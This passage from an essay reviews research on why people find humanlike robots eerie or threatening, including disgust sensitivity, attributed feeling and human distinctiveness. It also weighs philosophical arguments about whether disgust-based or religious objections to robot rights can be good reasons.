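*Individual differences predict sensitivity to the uncanny valley* (MacDorman and Entezari, 2015) provides the most direct evidence on disgust sensitivity and humanlike machines. MacDorman and Entezari measured nine traits in American students, 489 of whom then rated six short videos. The videos showed a robot vacuum cleaner, a humanoid robot, three androids and a horse trainer giving an interview.

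One of the nine traits was disgust at reminders that humans are mortal animals, which the researchers measured with eight items from the Disgust Scale–Revised. Respondents say, for example, whether it would bother them to touch a dead body or to watch someone take out a glass eye. The table shows how this and some of the other traits correlated with ratings of the androids.

| Trait | Eeriness | Warmth |
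|---|---|---|
| Discomfort with robots in emotional situations | .41 | −.38 |
| Disgust at reminders of our animal nature | .34 | −.21 |
| Belief that humans are fundamentally different from robots | .28 | −.37 |
| Anxiety | .18 | −.13 |
| Religious fundamentalism | .12 | −.24 |

The first trait in the table predicts eeriness best, but it is itself an attitude toward robots. Disgust sensitivity is a more interesting predictor because none of the questions used to measure it mention machines.

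Common causes don't seem to explain much of the correlation of .34 between disgust and eeriness. The published correlations allow a rough check. People who see humans as fundamentally different from robots also tend to score higher on disgust (.30), so that belief might be responsible. Among people who hold it equally strongly, the correlation between disgust and eeriness would be

**(.34 − .30 × .28) ÷ √((1 − .30²) × (1 − .28²)) = .28**

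The same calculation gives .30 for people with equal anxiety and .32 for people who are equally fundamentalist. Women found the androids eerier than men did and also scored higher on disgust, but the figure is still about .32 for people of the same gender. Gender and religion are therefore less of a problem here than in the studies of sex robots and mind upload, though the calculation controls for only one of them at a time.

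It is less clear that the trait is disgust. Only three of the eight items mention disgust, and MacDorman and Entezari acknowledge that the others probably also measure fear. Royzman and colleagues found that feeling "creeped out" predicted opposition to new technologies but nausea did not, and the same could be true of androids.

The videos are another problem. Two of the three androids had open skulls with exposed wires, and the third protested while somebody hurt its arm. A person who can't bear to see a glass eye come out may simply dislike the sight of an open head. Showing the same android with its skull closed would help separate that reaction from discomfort with a humanlike machine.

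The belief that humans are fundamentally different from robots comes close to treating the boundary between them as fixed. It predicted coldness towards the androids better than eeriness, whereas disgust predicted eeriness better. MacDorman and Entezari suspect that the belief is learned, partly from religion, and that disgust reflects an evolved tendency to avoid threats. In their statistical model, religious fundamentalism affects reactions to androids mainly through belief in human uniqueness and attitudes to robots, but they assumed this order and did not test it. The questionnaire on human uniqueness also includes an item about being made in God's image, so some of its correlation with fundamentalism (.56) comes from overlapping content.

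Burleigh (2015), in *A challenge to the study of individual differences in uncanny valley sensitivity*, objected that group-level results can hide very different individual patterns. Two students might rate the androids as equally eerie, even though one finds every robot eerie and the other finds only the androids eerie. The objection is somewhat weaker here because the traits predicted reactions to androids more often than reactions to the other figures, and none predicted how eerie the horse trainer seemed.

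More recently, Diel and Lewis (2024) tested five traits in *Domain-general and -specific individual difference predictors of an uncanny valley*. They also found an effect of disgust sensitivity, but it predicted how uncanny people found only some of the things they were shown. Fear of clowns predicted uneasiness at androids, clowns, and distorted faces and bodies. Since clowns are human, people who dislike both clowns and androids may be reacting to strange faces, whether or not a machine is involved.

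### Machines that feel

People might find a humanlike face disturbing because it suggests that the machine has feelings. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, tested this in three experiments. In the first, 120 people watched a 12-second video of Kaspar, a robot with a lifelike face. Some saw the face, and others saw only the wiring at the back. Viewers rated from 1 to 5 how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt. The average was 1.77 for those who saw the face and 1.32 for those who saw the wiring.

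Viewers who saw Kaspar's face also thought the robot more capable of feeling pain and fear, but no more capable of planning or self-control. Those who attributed more feeling to it were more unnerved (β = .42), while the planning ability they attributed to it was unrelated to their unease (β = −.05). These correlations alone can't show that attributing feeling to Kaspar caused the unease.

The second experiment involved no face. Gray and Wegner gave 45 people one of three descriptions of a supercomputer: an ordinary but powerful machine, one that could plan ahead and control itself, or one that could feel hunger, fear and other emotions. Average unease was 1.22 for the ordinary computer, 1.36 for the one that could plan and 3.27 for the one that could feel. Each group had only about 15 people, but the gap between the computer that could feel and the other two is far too large to be due to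 chance.

In the third experiment, 44 people read about a man who was normal, could not plan, or could not feel pain, pleasure or fear. The man who could not feel unnerved readers more (2.88) than the normal man (1.88) or the man who could not plan (1.98). Gray and Wegner conclude that people expect humans to feel and machines not to, and become uneasy when either expectation fails.

The choice of emotions may have exaggerated the result for the computer. Participants may have worried about what a powerful machine would do if it were hungry and afraid, and a computer that enjoyed music might have alarmed them less.

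Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in four online experiments with descriptions of a new generation of robots. Robots that could feel seemed eerier to people than robots that could plan, and those seemed eerier than robots that were mere tools. Gray and Wegner had not found this second difference for their computer.

Reactions may have changed since then. Gray and Wegner thought that a sophisticated chatbot that conveyed emotions might be unnerving, yet many people now confide in companion chatbots that mainly convey emotions. Perhaps these users got used to the idea, or never minded it. They may also see the chatbot's emotions as a performance, which wouldn't violate their expectation that machines don't feel.

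### How one belief can produce both sympathy and unease

Gray and Wegner's results suggest a connection between mind attribution and category violation, which have so far looked like competing explanations of opposition to robot rights. If people regard feeling as what separates humans from machines, a machine that feels violates the boundary between them. Believing that a robot can suffer would then give people a reason to protect it and also make them recoil from it.

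When an experiment tells people that a robot feels, the measured change in their support for its rights may combine two opposing effects. In an invented example, each extra point of feeling that people attribute to a robot directly raises their support by 0.50 points. It also raises their unease by 0.60 points, and each point of unease lowers support by 0.20 points. The net effect is an increase in support of 0.50 − (0.60 × 0.20) = 0.38 points.

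Suppose that unease has a stronger effect on easily disgusted people, with each point lowering their support by 0.70. The net effect for them is then 0.50 − (0.60 × 0.70) = 0.08. Evidence that robots suffer would raise support among most people but hardly change it in this group. A researcher might conclude that easily disgusted people don't care whether robots feel, although in this example they care as much as anyone else and their unease nearly cancels the effect. Measuring unease separately from attributed feeling would reveal the difference.

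Unease could also influence whether people attribute feeling to machines, since someone who can't bear the thought of a suffering machine may avoid it by deciding that machines can't suffer. Nobody knows how common either process is. Gray and Wegner's experiments show that attributing feeling to machines can cause unease. They don't show that this unease makes people oppose rights, because Gray and Wegner did not measure disgust sensitivity or support for rights.

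### Threats to human distinctiveness

People may also resist humanlike robots because they want humans to remain special. Research on human groups suggests that people feel threatened when another group becomes too similar to their own, and that they react harshly to impostors. For example, gay participants in one experiment thought that a straight person who claimed to be gay blurred the boundary between the groups. In *Blurring Human–Machine Distinctions*, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016) suspected that androids provoke the same reaction because they could pass as human.

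In one study, 182 people each looked at photographs of either a plainly mechanical robot, a humanoid with arms and legs, or an android with a realistic face. They then rated the damage the robot might do to humans and human identity, with items such as "The robot seems to lessen the value of human existence". On a scale from 1 to 7, mechanical robots averaged 2.19, humanoids 2.62 and androids 3.23. The category-violation explanation predicts this order. All three averages are below the midpoint of 4, though, so on average participants did not find even the androids especially threatening.

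Ratings of how human the robot looked statistically accounted for the whole increase in perceived damage. With each step from mechanical robot to humanoid to android, these ratings rose by 1.84 points, and each of those points was associated with 0.39 more points of perceived damage. The indirect effect is therefore about 0.7 (1.84 × 0.39). This exceeds the total effect of 0.51, so the direct effect must be about −0.2. The paper reports the direct effect as positive, but it is not statistically significant with either sign. One of the three items measuring appearance is that the robot looks "too much like a human", which is already a complaint, so part of the link with perceived damage comes from the item's wording.

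In a second study, 51 students, 49 of them women, rated every kind of robot. They thought androids did the most to undermine the distinction between humans and machines, which explained why they expected androids to do more damage.

Ferrari and colleagues found no sign that attributed feeling explained the perceived damage. This seems to conflict with Gray and Wegner's results, but an experiment with photographs, though a good test of appearance, is a poor test of feeling. Ferrari and colleagues' photographs raised average attributed feeling only from 1.35 for mechanical robots to 2.39 for androids on a seven-point scale, while ratings of humanlike appearance rose from 1.22 to 4.91. Gray and Wegner's description of the computer raised attributed feeling from 1.03 to 4.53 on a five-point scale.

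*I, Robot* (2020) replicated the main result with three groups of 55, 60 and 67 students, again mostly women. Androids seemed to threaten the distinction between humans and machines because of how they looked, and the feelings students attributed to them again did not explain that threat. If anything, students who attributed more feeling to robots were more worried about them. In the second group, the correlation between the feeling students attributed to a mechanical robot and the damage they expected it to do was .49. For humanoids and androids it was about .2, which could be due to chance in a group of 60.

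A robot can also seem threatening because of what it can do. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only obey. Viewers who thought the robots were autonomous saw robots in general as a greater threat to human identity and to jobs, safety and resources, and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped to explain this opposition, but the practical threats often explained more of it, which suggests that perceived harm matters at least as much as concern about what makes humans special.

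*Authentic impediments* (Mays, 2024) varied how humanlike robots were and found no significant effect on people's fear of robots. People's beliefs, including the belief that robots threaten human identity, predicted that fear better. This is hard to explain if a robot's appearance triggers the reaction, and it suggests that some people feel threatened by robots before they encounter one.

Threat also differs from disgust, though researchers sometimes use similar names for them. Ferrari and colleagues took their damage items from a group labelled "Repulsion" in a Japanese questionnaire. The items concern whether robots could harm relationships, control humans or serve evil purposes, and a person could agree with all of them without feeling disgusted. Similarly, a chess champion who resents losing to a computer feels that something human has lost its value, but doesn't find the computer revolting.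 None of these experiments on threat established that disgust was involved.

A perceived threat to human distinctiveness may have more to do with opposition to robot rights than eeriness does. Ferrari and colleagues cite a survey by Enz and others in which people reacted negatively to imagined robots that had the same rights as humans, such as citizenship, or worked as schoolteachers. Citizenship would give even a metal box a status close to that of humans, and someone who wants to keep humans distinct could object to that.

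### Does a humanlike body cost a machine moral concern?

The best experiment on moral concern for humanlike machines suggests that people care more about them, although any unease they cause might be expected to have the opposite effect. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) asked 1,163 people to rate how morally wrong it would be to harm AIs that varied in 11 features. They used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features at once so that researchers can estimate how much each one contributes to participants' judgments.

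All 11 features made harming the AI seem more wrong. The largest effects came from a humanlike physical body and from prosocial qualities, by which Ladak and colleagues mean expressing emotions, recognizing them in others, cooperating and making moral judgments. The effect of a humanlike body suggests that people did not see it mainly as a category violation, which might have reduced their concern. The videos of robot abuse likewise aroused more anger when the robot had two legs than when it was spider-like. In the Helsinki experiment on mind upload, people were no harsher when the scientist's mind went into an android instead of a computer.

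Ladak and colleagues suggest that people may grant an AI the highest level of moral concern only if it means well, because AIs often seem threatening. Consistent with this, Złotowski and colleagues found that viewers were more hostile to robots after watching ones that could supposedly disobey.

Emotional expression also increased concern for the robot, although Gray and Wegner found that people are unnerved by a machine that feels. The two results are compatible because people can feel uneasy about something and still think it wrong to harm it. Many people find a corpse eerie but would be appalled if someone kicked one. Eeriness might make people avoid a robot or refuse to buy one without changing how they think it may be treated.

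The conjoint experiment does not rule out a role for eeriness. Participants read descriptions, and someone who reads that an AI has a humanlike body may picture an attractive actor from a science fiction film. They are less likely to picture the flaws that put a figure in Mori's valley, such as rubbery skin or lips that move out of time with the voice. The experiment also measured how wrong people thought it was to harm an AI. A humanlike body could make people more willing to protect a robot from abuse but less willing to let it marry or vote, since those rights would admit it to human society.

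An average increase can also hide a minority who react the other way. Suppose that a humanlike body makes harm seem 0.6 points more wrong to three-quarters of participants and 0.2 points less wrong to the rest. The average would still rise by 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.40 points. If most of that minority had high disgust sensitivity or strong sanctity concerns, the category-violation explanation could be correct only for them. Researchers could test this by adding the Three-Domain Disgust Scale and the purity subscale to a conjoint experiment and checking whether a humanlike body increases moral concern less among high scorers.

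## Whether an objection rooted in disgust can still be a good reason

Someone who opposes robot rights because the idea disgusts them or offends their sense of the sacred could still be right. Psychologists can explain where an opinion comes from, but whether robots should have rights is a moral question, and philosophers disagree about whether disgust should count for anything in answering it.

### Kass on the wisdom of repugnance

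The best-known defence of disgust is Kass's *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998), an essay first published in 1997, soon after scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Kass wanted to ban human cloning. He admits that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But he believes that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason can't fully put into words.

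In "The Wisdom of Repugnance", Leon Kass says that nobody can give an argument that fully accounts for the horror of father-daughter incest, sex with animals, eating human flesh, rape or murder, yet nobody thinks the horror is suspect for that reason. He puts cloning in the same group. He concludes that widespread revulsion is prima facie evidence of a violation, which stands until somebody answers it, and that those who dismiss it as timidity or superstition bear the burden of argument.

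Kass also offers arguments that would deserve an answer even if nobody found cloning disgusting. He argues that cloning would be an experiment on a child who can't consent, that it would turn having children into a kind of manufacture, and that it would give the cloners too much power over the cloned.

Kass was writing about human reproduction, though McConnell and Kennett presume that he would extend his view to a range of enhancement technologies. Extending it to robot rights is harder because his evidence is that revulsion is widespread. On average, participants in the Helsinki studies did not find even a mind upload very disgusting, and most people whom De Graaf and colleagues surveyed wanted robots protected from abuse. Kass also asserts that novelty alone doesn't explain why cloning repels people. For robots, novelty is one of the main rival explanations, so a defender of repugnance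 would have to rule it out.

### Nussbaum on disgust and despised groups

In *Hiding from Humanity*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2004) answers Kass by name. She thinks emotions such as anger can be reasonable or unreasonable depending on the case, but she considers disgust less reliable because its core is the thought of contamination. She argues that people who are uncomfortable with having an animal body project that discomfort onto vulnerable groups.

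Jews, women, gay men, mixed-race couples and disabled people have all been targets of disgust. Kass's position is monstrous if he says that disgust was a good guide in all these cases. If he says it was a bad guide in some, he needs a criterion for telling good disgust from bad, and he doesn't provide one.

Nussbaum also objects that most of the acts on Kass's list harm somebody who has not consented, so we can explain why they are wrong without mentioning disgust. This answer is incomplete, because her reply about incest assumes that the daughter is a child, whereas Kass wrote "even with consent". He could also say that he never denied the harm, only that it accounts for all of the horror.

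Her historical argument shows that disgust has often led people to exclude beings whose interests mattered, but not that robots are such beings. The people on her list could always suffer, while whether robots can is part of the dispute.

Disgust is evidence that a practice is wrong only if people feel it at a larger share of wrong practices than of harmless ones. In an invented example, 20 of 100 new practices are wrong, and people feel disgust at 12 of these and at 32 of the 80 harmless ones. Of the 44 practices that disgust people, 12 are wrong, or about 27 per cent, compared with 20 per cent of all the practices. Disgust is then evidence, but too weak to put the burden of argument on anyone. If people felt disgust at only 8 of the wrong practices and still at 32 of the harmless ones, 8 of the 40 disgusting practices would be wrong. That is also 20 per cent, so disgust would not be evidence.

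### Kelly's debunking argument

Another philosopher, Daniel Kelly, argues in *Selective Debunking Arguments, Folk Psychology, and Empirical Moral Psychology* that disgust has no moral authority because of how it evolved. One part of the disgust system protected our ancestors from poisonous food, and another from parasites and infection. Missing a real poison could be fatal, while refusing good food usually did little harm, so the system errs towards false alarms.

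Disgust later came to enforce social norms and group boundaries as well, but it kept features suited to avoiding disease. One is the worry that a single touch contaminates, which is sensible when the danger is disease but produces irrational fears of moral taint when applied to people. Kelly adds that what disgusts people varies a great deal between cultures, and that disgust makes it easier to dehumanize others.

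A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by exposing its source. Kelly's does not concern robots, but adding a premise about them (the third below) gives the following version:

1. If a psychological mechanism is problematic in a relevant way, and we can identify the judgments it influences, we should discount the intuitions it produces and be suspicious of those judgments.
2. Disgust is problematic in a relevant way.
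3. Disgust influences opposition to robot rights.
4. Therefore, we should discount any intuition that robot rights are disgusting, and be suspicious of opposition to the extent that disgust influences it.

### Where the argument can fail

Premise 3 is an empirical claim with little direct support, since the best evidence concerns mind upload and paid sex, not robot rights. Even a well-established correlation would be weak evidence about a particular opponent. Sexual disgust predicted views on mind upload only loosely, so anyone who dismissed a critic's objection to it as mere disgust would often be wrong.

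Premise 2 depends on what "problematic" means, and Kelly admits that he can't define it. He expects philosophers to assess each mechanism case by case. Fischer's *Disgust as Heuristic* summarizes the reply from defenders of disgust, which is that the usual objections show either too much or too little. The objections might discredit every emotion, since every emotion gives false alarms and has a history that doesn't fully fit its present use. Or they might show only that disgust sometimes misleads us, which nobody denies.

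Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, notes that debunkers usually want to discredit only some moral beliefs, but a parallel argument threatens every belief about value. If evolution shaped our feelings for survival, not for moral truth, then even our conviction that suffering is bad is open to doubt. He also points out that such arguments presuppose objective moral truths that our feelings could get wrong.

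Kelly can partly answer the threat to all moral beliefs. He argues that particular features of disgust, such as its sensitivity to contamination, suit it to avoiding disease and not to moral judgment. He doesn't claim that an evolutionary origin alone discredits a feeling. He would still have to show that the feelings he relies on instead are better suited to moral judgment.

The conclusion also does not establish that robots should have rights. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane discusses the suggestion that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if that were true, Marx's critics would still have to find fault with his reasons. Kelly agrees that a judgment accompanied by disgust may be correct, and even justified, but claims that disgust isn't what justifies it. Even if a person felt revulsion at all and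 only the things that are really wrong, he argues, her judgments would still need some other standard to justify them.

A person who is disgusted by the thought of a robot citizen may also have a good argument against it. Feeling disgust first doesn't make the argument worse, though it does give the person reason to check it more carefully than they would like.

### Judging disgust by its record

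Fischer defends a middle position. He thinks disgust works as a heuristic, a quick rule that is often good enough. The rule is that if something is disgusting and people in our community wouldn't do it, it is wrong. On this view, disgust indicates that someone is breaking a norm the community cares about, but it doesn't show whether the norm deserves respect. Whether to trust disgust depends on how reliable it has been in similar cases.

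He illustrates this with a man called Steve, who feels disgust at gay sex and then at one unfamiliar sexual practice after another. Each time, Steve finds no good argument against the practice, so he should stop trusting his disgust about sex. But Steve also feels disgust at dog fighting and factory farms, and he easily finds independent reasons to object to them. When the slaughter of well-treated animals on a family farm disgusts him too, he may trust the feeling for a while even though he can't yet defend it.

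For robots, it is hard to decide which cases are similar. On Fischer's account, Steve has little reason to trust his disgust at a robot brothel. If robot rights belong with earlier disputes about who counts as a full member of society, disgust has a very poor record, as Nussbaum's list of its victims shows. If the treatment of animals is the closest comparison, disgust might count in the robots' favour, because it would be directed at the person being cruel. Someone revolted by a man torturing a humanoid robot would then have some reason to trust the feeling.

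### Objections that need neither disgust nor a view about machine feeling

Suppose a delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's leg. If the law treats the robot as a person that is legally responsible for its own actions, the company behind it may be able to tell the pedestrian to sue the robot, which probably has no money. This would be just as unfair if the robot felt pain.

Pope Leo XIV raised a worry of this kind on 30 October 2026, in an address to a Vatican meeting on AI (official Italian text in Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*). The second of his five points was that machines are tools, not persons. He said some people now propose giving these systems rights or even legal personhood. In the English version, which *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026) quotes at length, he warned that this approach "risks obscuring human responsibility"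 and leaving people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity".

Just before the warning, the Pope quoted his encyclical (a formal letter on church teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), which denies that AIs undergo experiences, possess a body or feel joy or pain. So he objects on grounds of both responsibility and feeling, and he did not say whether he would still oppose rights for a machine that could suffer. But his warning about responsibility doesn't depend on the denial, and someone who thinks that AIs may be conscious could accept it.

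None of his five points appeals to disgust, impurity or unnaturalness. He told his listeners that they probably shared a certain unease (*disagio* in Italian) about the development of AI, but he then complained that people know which direction to take and are not doing enough to follow it.

The encyclical calls for clear responsibility at every stage, from the people who design a system to those who rely on it for decisions, so that an identifiable person has to justify each decision and put right any harm. This is a strong reason not to let robots carry liability in place of their makers, but it is not a reason to oppose a law against tormenting robots. Cruelty laws protect dogs, and an owner can still have to pay when the dog bites. Even legal personhood for robots might be acceptable if makers and owners stayed liable as well. An opponent who would still object under those conditions must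 have another reason.

Other objections start from human dignity. In his third point, the Pope said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must stay under effective human oversight. That would be a reason to oppose robot jurors for the sake of the accused. According to the encyclical, when an algorithm judges who is worthy and nobody bears responsibility, the exclusion looks neutral and becomes hard to challenge. Voting raises a different problem, because software is easy to copy. A company could create a million voters overnight, and the problem for the other voters would be the same whether or not the copies had feelings.

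A vaguer objection is that giving rights to machines would devalue human rights. People who say this need to explain how, since laws that protect animals don't seem to have had that effect. Without an explanation, the objection is hard to distinguish from a mere feeling that robots are out of place.

### Why a religious objection is not automatically disgust

We can't safely assume that the Pope's objection is a sanctity concern just because of who he is, or that it stems from disgust just because researchers often link the two. Purity scores reflect religiosity more than disgust, and believers in an afterlife were divided about mind upload rather than revolted by it. A theologian, like a lawyer, can calmly conclude that machines are not persons.

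ICLRS's *What Do You Say AI Am?* (2026), a commentary on law and religion, treats the question of what it means to be human as central to the encyclical. The objection is therefore partly about categories, but a person can draw a firm line between humans and machines without finding machines disgusting. This focus may also affect how the Pope's followers respond to evidence. The Pope admits in the encyclical that the inner workings of current AI systems remain largely unknown, yet he states flatly that these systems feel nothing. If his confidence comes from a view of the human person, new findings about the machines may not change it.

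To show that disgust drives a religious objection, researchers would have to measure disgust in the people who raise it and find that it predicts opposition among those who are equally religious. The same evidence might show that some of them use doctrine to defend a feeling they already had. Secular opponents can use arguments about liability in the same way.

Nussbaum argues that a view based on a divine purpose in nature should carry no weight in a pluralist state's law unless its supporters can explain it in terms that might persuade outsiders. The argument about responsibility passes this test easily, and Marcus, a cognitive scientist who heard the speech, endorses all five points. A claim that only beings with a God-given soul can hold rights would probably fail. That would make the claim unsuitable as a basis for law, but would not show that it was false or that its believers felt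 disgust.

### Sympathy for humanlike machines

Kelly's first premise doesn't mention disgust, so it applies to any unreliable feeling, including the sympathy that leads some people to support robot rights. People tend to object more to harming a machine if it has a humanlike body, but body shape is poor evidence that a machine can suffer.

A debunker could argue that sympathy evolved among creatures whose faces and cries were fairly good signs of what they felt. A manufacturer can now add a face or a trembling voice to a machine without giving it any feelings. The Vatican's encyclical similarly warns that chatbots' imitated empathy can create the illusion of a relationship with a real person. Sympathy can also fail in the other direction. If a program in a data centre could suffer, people might feel no sympathy for it because they would have nothing to look at.

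Supporters can reply that sympathy at least responds to signs of suffering, which would matter morally if genuine, whereas disgust responds to signs of contamination. This difference makes sympathy the better guide with animals, whose bodies and behaviour resemble ours for related biological reasons. The advantage is smaller with machines, because designers choose which signs of suffering a machine shows.

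Supporters of robot rights may argue that it is worse to torment a machine that feels than to protect one that doesn't. This argument for caution doesn't depend on sympathy. But it applies equally to a humanoid and a plain metal box if the evidence of feeling is the same, so a supporter who would protect only the humanoid is relying on its appearance.
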